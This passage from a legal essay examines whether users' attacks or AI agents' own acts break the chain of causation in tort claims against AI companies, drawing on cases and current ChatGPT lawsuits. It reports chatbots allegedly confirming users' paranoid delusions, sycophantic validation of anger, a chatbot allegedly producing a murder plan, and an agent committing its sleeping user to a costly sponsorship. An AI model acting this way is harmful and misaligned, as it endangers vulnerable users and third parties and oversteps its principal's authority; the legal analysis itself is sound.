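*Weirum* is the closest match for a chatbot that confirms a delusion. The radio station gave its listeners a reason to behave dangerously, not just an opportunity, and kept renewing that reason while they drove. A chatbot has a similar influence when it confirms a frightened user's belief, night after night, that the neighbour is plotting. The chatbot can also respond to signs that the danger is growing because it processes the user's replies, whereas the disc jockey could not hear the teenagers' cars.

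The comparison with *Weirum* has two weak points. The teenagers were reckless but did not mean to hurt anyone, whereas the user attacks the neighbour on purpose, so a judge would be more inclined to apply section 448. The station also told its listeners to hurry, while a chatbot may confirm a belief without suggesting that the user act on it. A California appeal court drew a similar distinction in *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), where children had allegedly copied a scene in a television film when they attacked a girl. The court refused to follow *Weirum* because the film had not urged anyone to act.

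*Pagett* helps with the first weak point. A user who believes that the neighbour is about to kill them feels something like the pressure the officers felt. Unlike the officers, the user is wrong about the danger, so nobody would call the attack reasonable. But if a company's product persuaded the user that the danger was real, the company will find it hard to describe the attack as a wholly free choice.

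*Dorset Yacht* fits a different complaint, that the company saw the danger and did nothing. The company cannot detain a user, but it can end the conversation, suspend the account or tell someone. American courts have sometimes required therapists to tell someone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly held the man and released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

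### The knife maker

The most detailed English discussion of misuse is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on liability for AI harms, published on 7 July 2026. The statement is an opinion and does not bind any court, although LawtechUK, which set up the Taskforce, calls it authoritative. English judges will probably take it seriously. They have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, and the head of civil justice, Sir Geoffrey Vos, has praised this one.

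The Taskforce compares an AI company with a manufacturer of knives. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains, the manufacturer presumably knows that some customers will stab people, but is not generally liable because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. The Taskforce treats a bad actor's misuse of AI in the same way, with exceptions for obviously dangerous AI that lacked suitable safeguards and for misuse that the company could and should have prevented. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. (Harm that the AI causes by acting autonomously gets separate treatment.)

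The first exception resembles Goff's shed full of fireworks. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's view that it is "not impossible" for a developer to be responsible for creating a source of danger, though such cases are likely to be rare. The law firm doubts that the knife is a fair comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do much more harm to many more people. It also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), where the Court of Appeal allowed a claim over a ship sold for scrap to continue. The seller's side allegedly knew that the ship would go to a Bangladeshi yard with dangerous working practices. The claimant had only to show an arguable case, so the decision leaves such liability possible but does not establish it.

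The scale of the possible harm is mainly a reason to demand more precautions. It increases L, the size of the loss in Judge Hand's formula, but does not make the criminal's decision any less independent. A better objection to the comparison is that a knife does not talk to its user, which matters in three ways.

*The user may reveal a plan.* A knife manufacturer never learns what a customer wants the knife for, but a chatbot may process a message that describes the user's purpose. The chatbot is then more like the shopkeeper who knew about the planned stabbing. In Hart and Honoré's view, even that shopkeeper does not cause the wound. Talking to the user therefore does not necessarily keep the causal chain intact, but it makes the Taskforce's second exception easier to satisfy, because a company that can detect a plan has a better chance of preventing it.

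*The company keeps control.* A manufacturer can't control a knife after it leaves the factory, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the replies or close the user's account at any time before the attack. This difference disappears if the developer has released the model for anyone to download and run.

*The product may help form the user's purpose.* A knife manufacturer escapes liability for a stabbing because the knife did not influence the criminal's decision. That reasoning fails if months of conversation with a chatbot gave the user the belief they acted on. It is also odd to call such a user a bad actor who misused the system, since confiding one's fears to a chatbot is among its most ordinary uses. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that the Taskforce itself accepts that the developer of a general-purpose model may owe a duty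 where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. That description fits a deluded user better than misuse does.

The comparison works well for a user who arrives with a plan and asks for ordinary information. A chatbot that refused every question about opening hours or crowds would be useless to millions of harmless people. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for claims over general-purpose models, partly because negligence takes account of a risky activity's benefits to others. The same reasoning supports the Taskforce's view that generality should count in a developer's favour, at least where a safeguard would block much innocent use.

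### One house, two estates, two courts

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then took his own life. He had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Both estates are suing OpenAI in separate courts over different deaths.

| | Adams's estate | Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
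| Who brings the claim | First County Bank, her executor | Emily Lyons, his administrator |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court, with the other coordinated ChatGPT cases | Federal court for the Northern District of California |
| Main issue | Whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing | Whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide |

The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted each of Soelberg's delusions and built them into a world in which he was a warrior with a divine purpose. According to Courthouse News, Lyons alleges that it told him he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. If that is right, he may have thought he was defending himself. But Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, dates the decline in his mental health to 2018, four years before ChatGPT existed. Both estates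 will have to show that the conversations made a difference to a man who was already ill.

In the bank's suit, Soelberg is a third party whose crime may have broken the chain of causation. In Lyons's suit, he is the victim, and the American rule on suicide applies, including its exception for illnesses the defendant caused. OpenAI could therefore win one case and lose the other, even though both involve the same messages.

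On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case proceed without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused either death. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court stand aside, in exceptional circumstances, for a similar case in a state court. Seeborg refused because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. Hagens Berman correctly lists the case as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but that label is easy to misread as a ruling on causation.

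His reasons still bear on causation. He pointed out that a model's encouragement of delusions could have caused Soelberg's suicide but not Adams's death, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. This is a serious point for the bank under section 449. Evidence that OpenAI knew GPT-4o could worsen users' suicidal thoughts would show that suicide was one of the hazards that made the design careless, but not that violence towards a relative was. The bank needs evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that a user whose paranoia the model confirmed might attack the person they feared.

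Hagens Berman's page now names William Orrick as the judge. As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have ruled on causation.

A suit like Lyons's would face another obstacle in England, where a rule prevents offenders from recovering for the results of their own crimes. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman with paranoid schizophrenia killed her mother during a psychotic episode, and the health trust admitted negligence in her care. The UK Supreme Court still rejected her claim for losses resulting from the killing, because she bore some responsibility for the crime. The rule would not affect a claim by the mother's estate.

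### Suits over other attacks

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the family of a man who died alleges in a federal lawsuit that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone. In the complaint, which CyberScoop quotes, the family argues that hundreds of chats "cumulatively" pointed to a plan that might involve Ikner's university.

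OpenAI's public response resembles the knife manufacturer's. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention* reproduces OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm. The point about public sources mainly concerns factual cause, since the gunman could have found the answers elsewhere. It does not address the complaint that nobody raised an alarm, because searching public sources would not have revealed his intentions to a company that could have reported them.

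OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss one of the Florida suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. *Weirum* supports her, though a Florida court need not follow it, and *Olivia N.* supports OpenAI if ChatGPT only supplied information. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reports that an injured woman filed another federal suit in October.

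Lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may test the Taskforce's second exception, although they are in American courts. The province has sued OpenAI in a California federal court, alleging that staff had flagged the attacker's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that another 30 suits over the shooting followed around the start of September, bringing the number of consumer harm suits against OpenAI to more than 50.

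If the province proves its allegation, people had read the messages and seen a threat, so OpenAI could not argue that only software had processed them. That would bring the case much closer to *Tarasoff*, although therapists have a professional relationship with their patients, and a California statute now limits their duty to protect to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A threat against a school may not identify anyone. The claimants would also have to prove that the police would probably have acted on a report and prevented the attack, which depends on what the messages contained and what the police already knew.

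As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a user's attack broke the chain of causation between an AI company's conduct and the victim's harm.

### The deluded attack with two users

In a first hypothetical case, a man with no delusions has quarrelled with his neighbour for years over a fence. He decides to hurt the neighbour and asks a chatbot how late the local buses run, because the neighbour comes home on one. He then waits at the stop and attacks him.

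The user's act is free, deliberate and informed, so it breaks the chain of causation under the English approach. It also breaks the chain under section 448, because a bus timetable gives a company no reason to expect an assault. The neighbour would probably fail to prove factual cause anyway, since the user could have read the timetable on the wall of the bus shelter. The Taskforce's comparison to a knife is fair here.

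The result is less certain if the man explains why he wants to know and the chatbot helps him work out where to wait. An English judge who applied the rule strictly would still find a break in causation, because the man's choice is as free as before. The neighbour would have to argue that the company should have prevented this use. An American jury could hold the company liable more directly under section 449, by finding that it was careless to provide a system that helps with announced assaults precisely because someone may commit one.

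The other user is a 58-year-old woman who lives alone and has never been violent. She starts hearing tapping through the wall and asks a chatbot about it. Over four months, the chatbot agrees that the tapping is a signal, reads hidden meanings into photographs of her neighbour's bins and discourages her from talking to her sister. One evening it tells her that the neighbour will probably come for her that night. She goes to his door and attacks him.

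The chatbot influenced her decision, though she did not use it as a weapon. If the company had test results showing that the model often confirmed paranoid beliefs about named people, and released it anyway, *Weirum* and section 449 would strongly favour the neighbour, because one of the main dangers of such a model is that a user will attack the person she fears. The company need not have foreseen who would attack or when. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view in a criminal case, *R v Maybin* (2012), where it was enough that the general nature of the later act was foreseeable.

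The content of the woman's false belief also matters. In 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed Field's conviction, departing from its own 2021 decision, and held that Farquhar's choice to drink could be an informed one despite his mistake about Field's intentions. The woman, too, knows what she is doing when she hurts someone. If the chatbot had convinced her only that the neighbour was spreading gossip, the false belief would have given her a bad reason for a deliberate attack, and a court could well find that the attack broke the chain of causation. A belief that he is about to kill her is different because it puts her under pressure. She acts from what she believes is necessity, and the company's product is one source of her fear.

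Her medical history could still defeat the claim. If she had held the same belief for two years and had already threatened the neighbour, the company could argue that she would have attacked him without the chatbot. If her sister and her doctor noticed the belief only after the conversations began, factual cause would be much easier to prove. A finding that she was legally insane at the time would also help the neighbour, because it would be strong evidence that she did not choose freely, but it would not establish that the chatbot had made her ill.

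An English court would also have to decide whether the company owed the neighbour a duty. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), a psychiatric patient murdered a four-year-old girl, and the Court of Appeal rejected her mother's claim against the health authority, largely because nobody could have identified the child as a likely victim. The neighbour has a stronger case on this point, because the woman had named him in her messages for months.

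Some users fall into both groups. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him. OpenAI can argue that someone who asks for a plan, and for help in getting away with it, is acting deliberately and knows the act is a crime. The claimant can reply that the request grew out of beliefs the product had already strengthened. A seriously ill person can still plan carefully, as New York's highest court recognised in *Fuller v. Preis*, so the later messages should not settle the question alone. But the alleged delusions were that the husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. Fear of losing money is a motive for murder, but losing money would not have put her in danger, so the claim will be stronger if she also believed he was about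 to harm her.

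## What must be foreseeable when the system is learned

A company sued over an attack like the one on the neighbour could leave the user's free choice aside and argue that nobody could have predicted what its chatbot would write. No employee wrote the messages about the tapping, and the developers could not have listed them in advance. The company would say that if the messages were unforeseeable, so was anything the user did because of them.

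A defendant could make the same argument in the other test cases, since no person chose the false fire announcement or the wrong dose either. Judges have heard similar arguments in cases about lamps, furnaces and bar fights. They generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if its details were not, so the result depends on how broadly they describe the harm and on what the defendant should have known at the time.

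### Nobody could have predicted those words

A developer cannot know how a learned system will handle every problem it meets after training. In 2016, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer raised the possibility that courts might treat what such a system learns after its release as a superseding cause of any harm that follows. Kowert (2017) traces the argument to Scherer in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*.

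*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Neither he nor the developer could have predicted that particular deal. Yao argues that if nobody can foresee how a harm will come about, proximate cause becomes a fiction that courts apply after the event.

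SCL reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce lists the unpredictable relationship between AI's inputs and outputs among the characteristics that create legal uncertainty. But the improbability of a reply's exact wording cannot separate safe systems from dangerous ones, because any long reply is almost impossible to predict word for word. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 words and has only two equally likely options for each. The chance of any particular reply is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a million million million million million, whether the reply is a soup recipe or a message that confirms a delusion.

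Developers can predict how often a system will produce a certain kind of reply without predicting the exact words. Au Yeung and colleagues, for example, found no safety intervention in about 40 per cent of their simulated conversations with deluded users.

Kowert also rejects the argument, relying on *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980). A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid, which set him on fire. He sued the contractor for failing to secure the site. New York's highest court held that the contractor could be liable without having anticipated the precise manner of the accident, and left the jury to decide whether the accident was foreseeable. Kowert expects courts likewise to ask whether misuse of an AI system was foreseeable, and to care little about exactly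 how the system would respond.

In 2017, Kowert assumed that a developer would sell a program, lose control of it and leave the buyer to shape its behaviour. That assumption is now dated, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers does most of the training itself, and can study the conversations and change the model afterwards. English lawyers also doubt that autonomy excuses a developer. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

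### A paraffin lamp and a bath of molten salt

The leading British case on unpredictable accidents is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). One evening in 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took a lamp and climbed down. After they came out, the boy tripped over the lamp and it fell into the hole. Paraffin vapour caught fire and exploded, sending flames about 30 feet high. The boy fell in and suffered severe burns.

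The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. According to the article *Remoteness of Damages*, the Post Office's lawyer accepted that minor burns might have been foreseeable but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. The House of Lords unanimously disagreed, because burns were likely once boys could get at the lamps, and an explosion was only one way of suffering them. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" and held that it was no defence that the lamp had caused the accident in an unpredictable way.

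Lord Reid made an exception for coincidences. If a tearoom carelessly lets children stand near a tea urn and the ceiling then falls and knocks the urn over, the tearoom is not liable merely because it failed to move the children away.

The children's conduct in *Hughes* helps claimants as much as the explosion does. The boys had meddled with equipment that was not theirs, but the defence dropped its argument that they were to blame. Lord Guest adopted the remark of a dissenting Scottish judge, Lord Carmont, that the Post Office could not escape liability by saying it had not foreseen every way the manhole and the lantern would "act upon the childish mind". A company that offers a companion chatbot to children is in a similar position. It cannot know which message will affect which child, but it can expect children to form attachments and to take what they read seriously.

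*Hughes* helps much less when the user is an adult who acted freely. Foreseeability does not help if the user's choice was free, deliberate and informed (*Kennedy*), or if it was very unreasonable (*McKew*). The company still has these two defences even if its unpredictability argument fails.

Nine months after *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal limited it in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Somebody accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people standing nearby, including Mr Doughty. Tests later showed that at such temperatures asbestos cement released water, which turned to steam. Factories in England and the United States had used these covers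 for more than 20 years without anyone suspecting this.

Doughty argued that a splash was foreseeable and that the eruption was in effect a large splash, but he lost. Lord Pearce, who in *Hughes* had called the explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable", thought it quite unrealistic to say the same of the eruption.

The two decisions are better distinguished by what people knew about the source of the danger than by the injury, since a splash and an eruption both burn people with hot liquid. Everyone knew that a paraffin lamp could burn a child, but nobody knew that the cover could make the bath erupt. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusion in a way no one has seen before is like the lamp if developers already know that chatbots tend to agree with deluded users. If reading a chatbot's replies turned out to cause an illness no scientist had suspected, the company could rely on *Doughty*.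 It could do so only until the risk became known, just as a factory that dropped a cover into its bath after the test results were known would have had no excuse.

### One attack at three levels

Even if only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, a court must still decide how to describe that kind. The clearest discussion is in a criminal case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Maybin* (2012). Two brothers attacked a man in a crowded bar, apparently because he had touched a ball on their pool table, and one of them knocked him unconscious. Within a minute a bouncer arrived, asked who had started the fight and hit the unconscious man hard on the back of the head. The victim died of bleeding in the brain, and the medical evidence could not establish which blows had killed him.

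The brothers argued that the bouncer's assault broke the chain of causation. Justice Karakatsanis considered three descriptions of what had to be foreseeable when they attacked the customer. The narrowest was this specific assault, by a bouncer on an unconscious customer. She thought that too demanding, because a fight may follow a likely course in general but be unpredictable in detail. The broadest was any further bodily harm, a test that would hardly ever excuse anyone. She chose the third, the general nature of the later act and the accompanying risk of harm. It was enough that other customers or staff might foreseeably step in with force, so the brothers had to face a new trial.

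The attack by the 58-year-old woman who heard tapping shows how much turns on the choice.

| Description | What the company had to foresee | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A woman attacks her neighbour after four months of messages about tapping and photographs of bins | Unforeseeable |
| Middle | A user attacks the person they fear after the chatbot confirms a paranoid belief | Depends on what the company knew or should have known about such users |
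| Broad | Somebody gets hurt after a conversation with the chatbot | Foreseeable |

The company's test results and complaint files can affect the outcome only under the middle description of what must be foreseeable. Under the narrow description the company wins every case regardless of the evidence, and under the broad one it loses every case.

Finding the middle is not easy, however. TheCourt.ca's *R v Maybin* criticised the judges for declining to identify a predictable approach to intervening acts. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Lozada* (2024) gives that criticism some support. A group attacked a man outside a Toronto rave, and one of them stabbed him through the heart. Two others took part in the violence, but the prosecution accepted that there was no evidence they knew or foresaw that anyone had a knife. The jury convicted both of manslaughter after the judge said it "may be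 enough" that continuing assaults were foreseeable.

All five judges accepted *Maybin*, but three upheld the convictions and two would have ordered a new trial. Justice Jamal, dissenting, thought jurors might have described the stabbing as an assault with a weapon, which the two men may not have been able to foresee. Justice Moreau, for the majority, thought that description was too narrow. Lawyers in the case of the deluded attack could likewise dispute whether the company had to foresee violence or only that the woman would confront her neighbour.

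Some English judges have defined the foreseeable risk more broadly, at least for children. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a boy was trying to repair an abandoned boat on council land when it slipped off a jack and paralysed him. The council was liable, and Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Interactive key cases* notes that the court classed the foreseeable risk simply as physical injury. That approach would help a child user's family. It is a doubtful guide to an adult's deliberate attack, because a court that defines the risk so broadly has no reason to distinguish a frightened user from a calculating one.

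### Using the complaint to choose the level

The scope-of-the-risk test in section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives a reason for choosing one description over another. It limits liability to harms from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, so the claimant has to identify what the company did wrong before anyone can say which harms are covered. Section 34, which Kowert quotes, applies the same test when another person's act is also a factual cause.

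The attack is within the risk if the neighbour complains that the company released a model that often confirmed paranoid beliefs about real people. If the neighbour complains only that the company failed to check its users' ages, the attack is outside the risk, because age checks protect children and the attacker was 58. Like the injured foot in the example of the child and the loaded gun, the attack would be outside the risk even if a check would by chance have kept her off the service.

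Kowert quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who reasoned much as Lord Hoffmann did in *Reeves*. Posner reasoned that a hospital that fails to watch a patient it knows to be suicidal cannot blame the suicide, just as a zoo cannot blame an escaped tiger.

American courts have applied this idea in two ways. Under what Kowert calls the *refocused-breach* approach, the harm that happened must have been serious and likely enough on its own to make the conduct careless. Under the *array-of-risks* approach, it need only be one of the foreseeable risks that together made the conduct careless. Suppose a safeguard would cost $3 million a year and prevent expected annual losses of $2 million from self-harm, $1.5 million from worsened illness and $200,000 from attacks on other people. Leaving it out was careless because those losses total $3.7 million. A neighbour who was attacked can recover under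 the array-of-risks approach, but not under the refocused-breach approach, because preventing $200,000 in losses would not justify spending $3 million.

Kowert reports that the array-of-risks approach is the modern trend. The approach helps claimants who never used the chatbot, but not if nobody could have foreseen their kind of harm. Adams's estate would still have to prove that violence towards relatives was foreseeable, but not that it was as common as self-harm.

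Kowert goes further and predicts that superseding cause will no longer be a complete shield for AI developers, because courts now treat most intervening acts as ordinary foreseeability problems and divide the blame. This prediction is too confident, since nearly all comparative-fault states had kept the doctrine at the time of the *Exxon Houston* case, and Kowert accepts that some courts still give extra weight to a third party's crime. Yao has a different reservation, that class-level foreseeability may establish that a developer owed a duty but does not settle how to divide the fault between the developer and the user.

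### Whose foresight, and when

In *Maybin*, the court considered what the brothers could have foreseen when they attacked the man, not when the bouncer arrived. A civil claimant likewise has to show what the company should have foreseen when it was careless. But a company that trains, releases, updates and runs a chatbot makes decisions over several years, and the claimant can choose which to challenge. The company usually knows more when it makes the later decisions.

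During training, a developer can foresee a model's tendencies. If it rewards the model for replies that users like, it should expect some flattery, because people tend to like being agreed with. At release, it should also know what competent testing would have revealed. The employer in *Doughty* was not to blame for its ignorance, because it had bought the covers from a reputable manufacturer and the trade had used them safely for two decades. The developer of a new model has no such record, so it will find it harder to say that it had no reason to test. In *Garcia*, detailed allegations that the defendants knew the risks before release were enough to support a duty.

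Reports after release can quickly change what is foreseeable. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had made the model too eager to please, so that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about users' mental health. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because its other results looked good.

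The dates matter for the current suits. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so his parents need other evidence of what OpenAI knew or should have known. By the time Soelberg killed his mother that August, OpenAI had publicly described a risk close to the one her estate alleges, and it would be hard to argue that no one could have imagined a model encouraging a user's anger or fears. But OpenAI had already withdrawn the update, so the account does not prove that the version Soelberg used had the same fault.

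In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure.

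The figures show that OpenAI could not treat a suicidal or psychotic user as unforeseeable. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many of these people would have been in crisis anyway. A family suing over a death in 2026 could simply cite the figures, but for an earlier death it would want internal documents showing when OpenAI first made such estimates, or evidence that a careful company would have made them sooner.

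*During a conversation*, the company may have information about a particular user. In Kowert's example, a driver with the right of way should watch the side road but need not slow down at every junction in case somebody ignores a stop sign. If the driver sees a car approaching too fast to stop, braking becomes reasonable because the danger is now much more likely. Similarly, a chatbot company need not treat every user as suicidal, but it must do more once its software has detected signs of danger.

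How much more depends partly on how reliable the detection is. Suppose 1,500 users in a million are in danger, the same 0.15 per cent, and the software flags 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about 12 per cent of the flagged users are in danger. That is too few to justify sending the police to someone's home, but enough to justify making the chatbot's next reply more careful, which does little harm if the flag is wrong. Repeated flags, such as the 377 that the Raine family alleges, usually justify a stronger response than a single flag, although a novelist writing about suicide might also set off many.

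The company may argue that it did not know about the flags because no employee read them. That could matter where a duty depends on actual knowledge of a particular person's plans, as in *Nguyen*, but it is a weak answer to a claim about careless design. Engineers who build software to detect suicidal messages have foreseen that users will send them, and they decide what happens after a flag. If nothing happens, the claimant can challenge that decision without proving that anyone at the company knew of the user.

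Different companies in the supply chain may also know different things. Legal IT Insider reports the Taskforce's view that application developers may owe duties when they know their AI will be used in a specific context, while developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for harm from unforeseeable uses. A firm that turns a general model into an app for bereaved people can foresee suicidal users even if it did not train the model. A&O Shearman adds that, in the Taskforce's view, software updates could help show that an application developer has assumed a duty of care. A firm that keeps updating its app would then struggle to argue that its responsibility ended at release.

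### One in a million, among a million users

A claimant may also try to prove foreseeability from the size of the company's user base. If each of N users has an independent chance p of reacting in some extreme way, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is one million, this chance is about 63 per cent. With ten million users, it is more than 99.99 per cent.

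The company can reply that the same is true of knives and cars. A manufacturer that sells millions of cars can be almost certain that some buyers will drive drunk, but few people think it should pay for every crash they cause. If near-certainty across all customers were enough, every successful company would have to compensate the people its customers injure. A start-up with the same chatbot but only 10,000 users would face a 1 per cent chance of an extreme reaction among them, so it might escape liability for an identical injury because it had fewer users.

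This reply is right, but it doesn't support the argument that the harm was unforeseeable. The arithmetic shows that reactions of this kind will happen, though not that the company should have done anything about them or that a particular user's act leaves the chain of causation intact.

Highway authorities face the same problem, as Kowert explains. They know that some motorists will speed, drink or fall asleep at the wheel. Redesigning every curve and putting up barriers for all of them would be far too expensive, and courts do not require it. But a Hawaii court held a city liable for failing to maintain the shoulder of a highway, which was a much smaller burden. Bad driving was equally foreseeable in both situations, and the difference was the cost of the precaution.

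A chatbot safeguard is best judged by the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose that over a year one user in a million has the extreme reaction, that each such reaction causes $5 million of harm, and that a safeguard would prevent half of them. With a million users, the safeguard saves an expected $2.5 million a year. It is worth having if its total cost, including the value of the useful answers it would block, is $500,000, but not if it is $20 million. For the start-up with 10,000 users, the expected saving is only $25,000. The number of users should therefore affect how much a company spends on safety, but not whether one user's reaction counts as breaking the chain of causation.

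The figure of 63 per cent also depends on users' reactions being independent, which is doubtful when they all talk to the same model. If an update has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw that gives each user a two-in-a-million risk of an extreme reaction, and otherwise carries no such risk, the average number of extreme reactions among a million users is still one, but the chance of at least one falls to about 43 per cent. The case for a precaution is unchanged because the expected loss is the same.

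The comparison with cars is also weaker when all users share one flawed model. A car manufacturer cannot make millions of drivers sober, but a chatbot company may be able to correct its model for every user at once. Developers will object that such corrections are harder than they sound. Kowert warns that after an accident a claimant's lawyer can easily make the repair look like a few lines of code, although new code may not fix a trained system so simply. Retraining may also create new errors. A court should therefore ask what the safeguard would have involved at the time and what else it would have changed.

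Companies are less likely to succeed with the broader argument that they can prevent harm only by giving up learned systems altogether. Kowert compares it with arguments that did not persuade juries in car cases. General Motors argued that a pickup truck has to have a petrol tank somewhere and that its trucks were safer overall than most vehicles, but the jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages. Kowert accepts that some judges may be more sympathetic to AI companies because they fear discouraging a useful technology. But a claimant can usually identify a safeguard that would have left the product useful, such as ending a conversation in which the model keeps confirming that a named neighbour is dangerous, instead of attacking the whole technology.

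A claimant should be able to show that such a safeguard was worth its cost if the company's tests had revealed the problem and a modest change would have reduced it. The attack by the woman who heard tapping is also one of the harms the safeguard was meant to prevent. Among millions of users, somebody is just as certain to use bus times to plan an assault. But unless the man at the bus stop had revealed his plan, his victim could not identify a reasonable precaution that the company had failed to take.

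## When the machine's own act is a link in the chain

An AI agent can do harm before any person reacts to it. The agent that committed its user to a sponsorship in Davos did so while he slept. A company whose agent behaves like this can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. It can also argue, more boldly, that the agent's unplanned act came between the company's conduct and the injury and so broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime might.

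### A defence that grows with automation

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, notes that defendants might argue that an AI system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that if the law can treat an AI system as an intervening agent, people can avoid liability by using one.

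Suppose a landlord employs a clerk who carelessly sends eviction notices to tenants who have paid their rent. If this injures a tenant, the landlord has to pay, because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. The landlord then replaces the clerk with an AI agent, which makes the same mistake. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) explains that vicarious liability covers only the wrongs of legal persons, so the tenant now has to prove that the landlord or the developer was careless. If the agent's act also broke the chain of causation, the tenant would lose even with that proof, and the landlord would have escaped liability by replacing the clerk with software.

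The Cambridge chapter predicts particular problems with "informational and decisional AI", which roughly means systems that give people information to act on and systems that make the decision themselves. A chatbot that recommends a dose is informational, and the company can argue that the user's choice to take it caused the harm. When an agent makes the decision, its act may be the last event before the harm. Without a user's choice to blame, the company has more reason to argue that the machine's act was the cause.

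The Law Commission defines an intervening cause as something unconnected with the defendant's conduct, which makes it unjustifiable to hold the defendant responsible. That definition suggests a reply, because an agent's act is connected with the conduct of both the developer, who built the system, and the deployer, who gave the agent its task and its access to other people. California has barred the defence by statute, but English judges will have to find an answer in the existing cases.

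### Neither a storm nor a stranger

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement accepted that the outputs of general-purpose models do not fit neatly into the usual kinds of intervening act, which are natural events and the acts of other people. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) agreed in its response, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), but warned against treating a system's learning of new behaviour as a fresh intervening act, because injured people might then have nobody to claim from.

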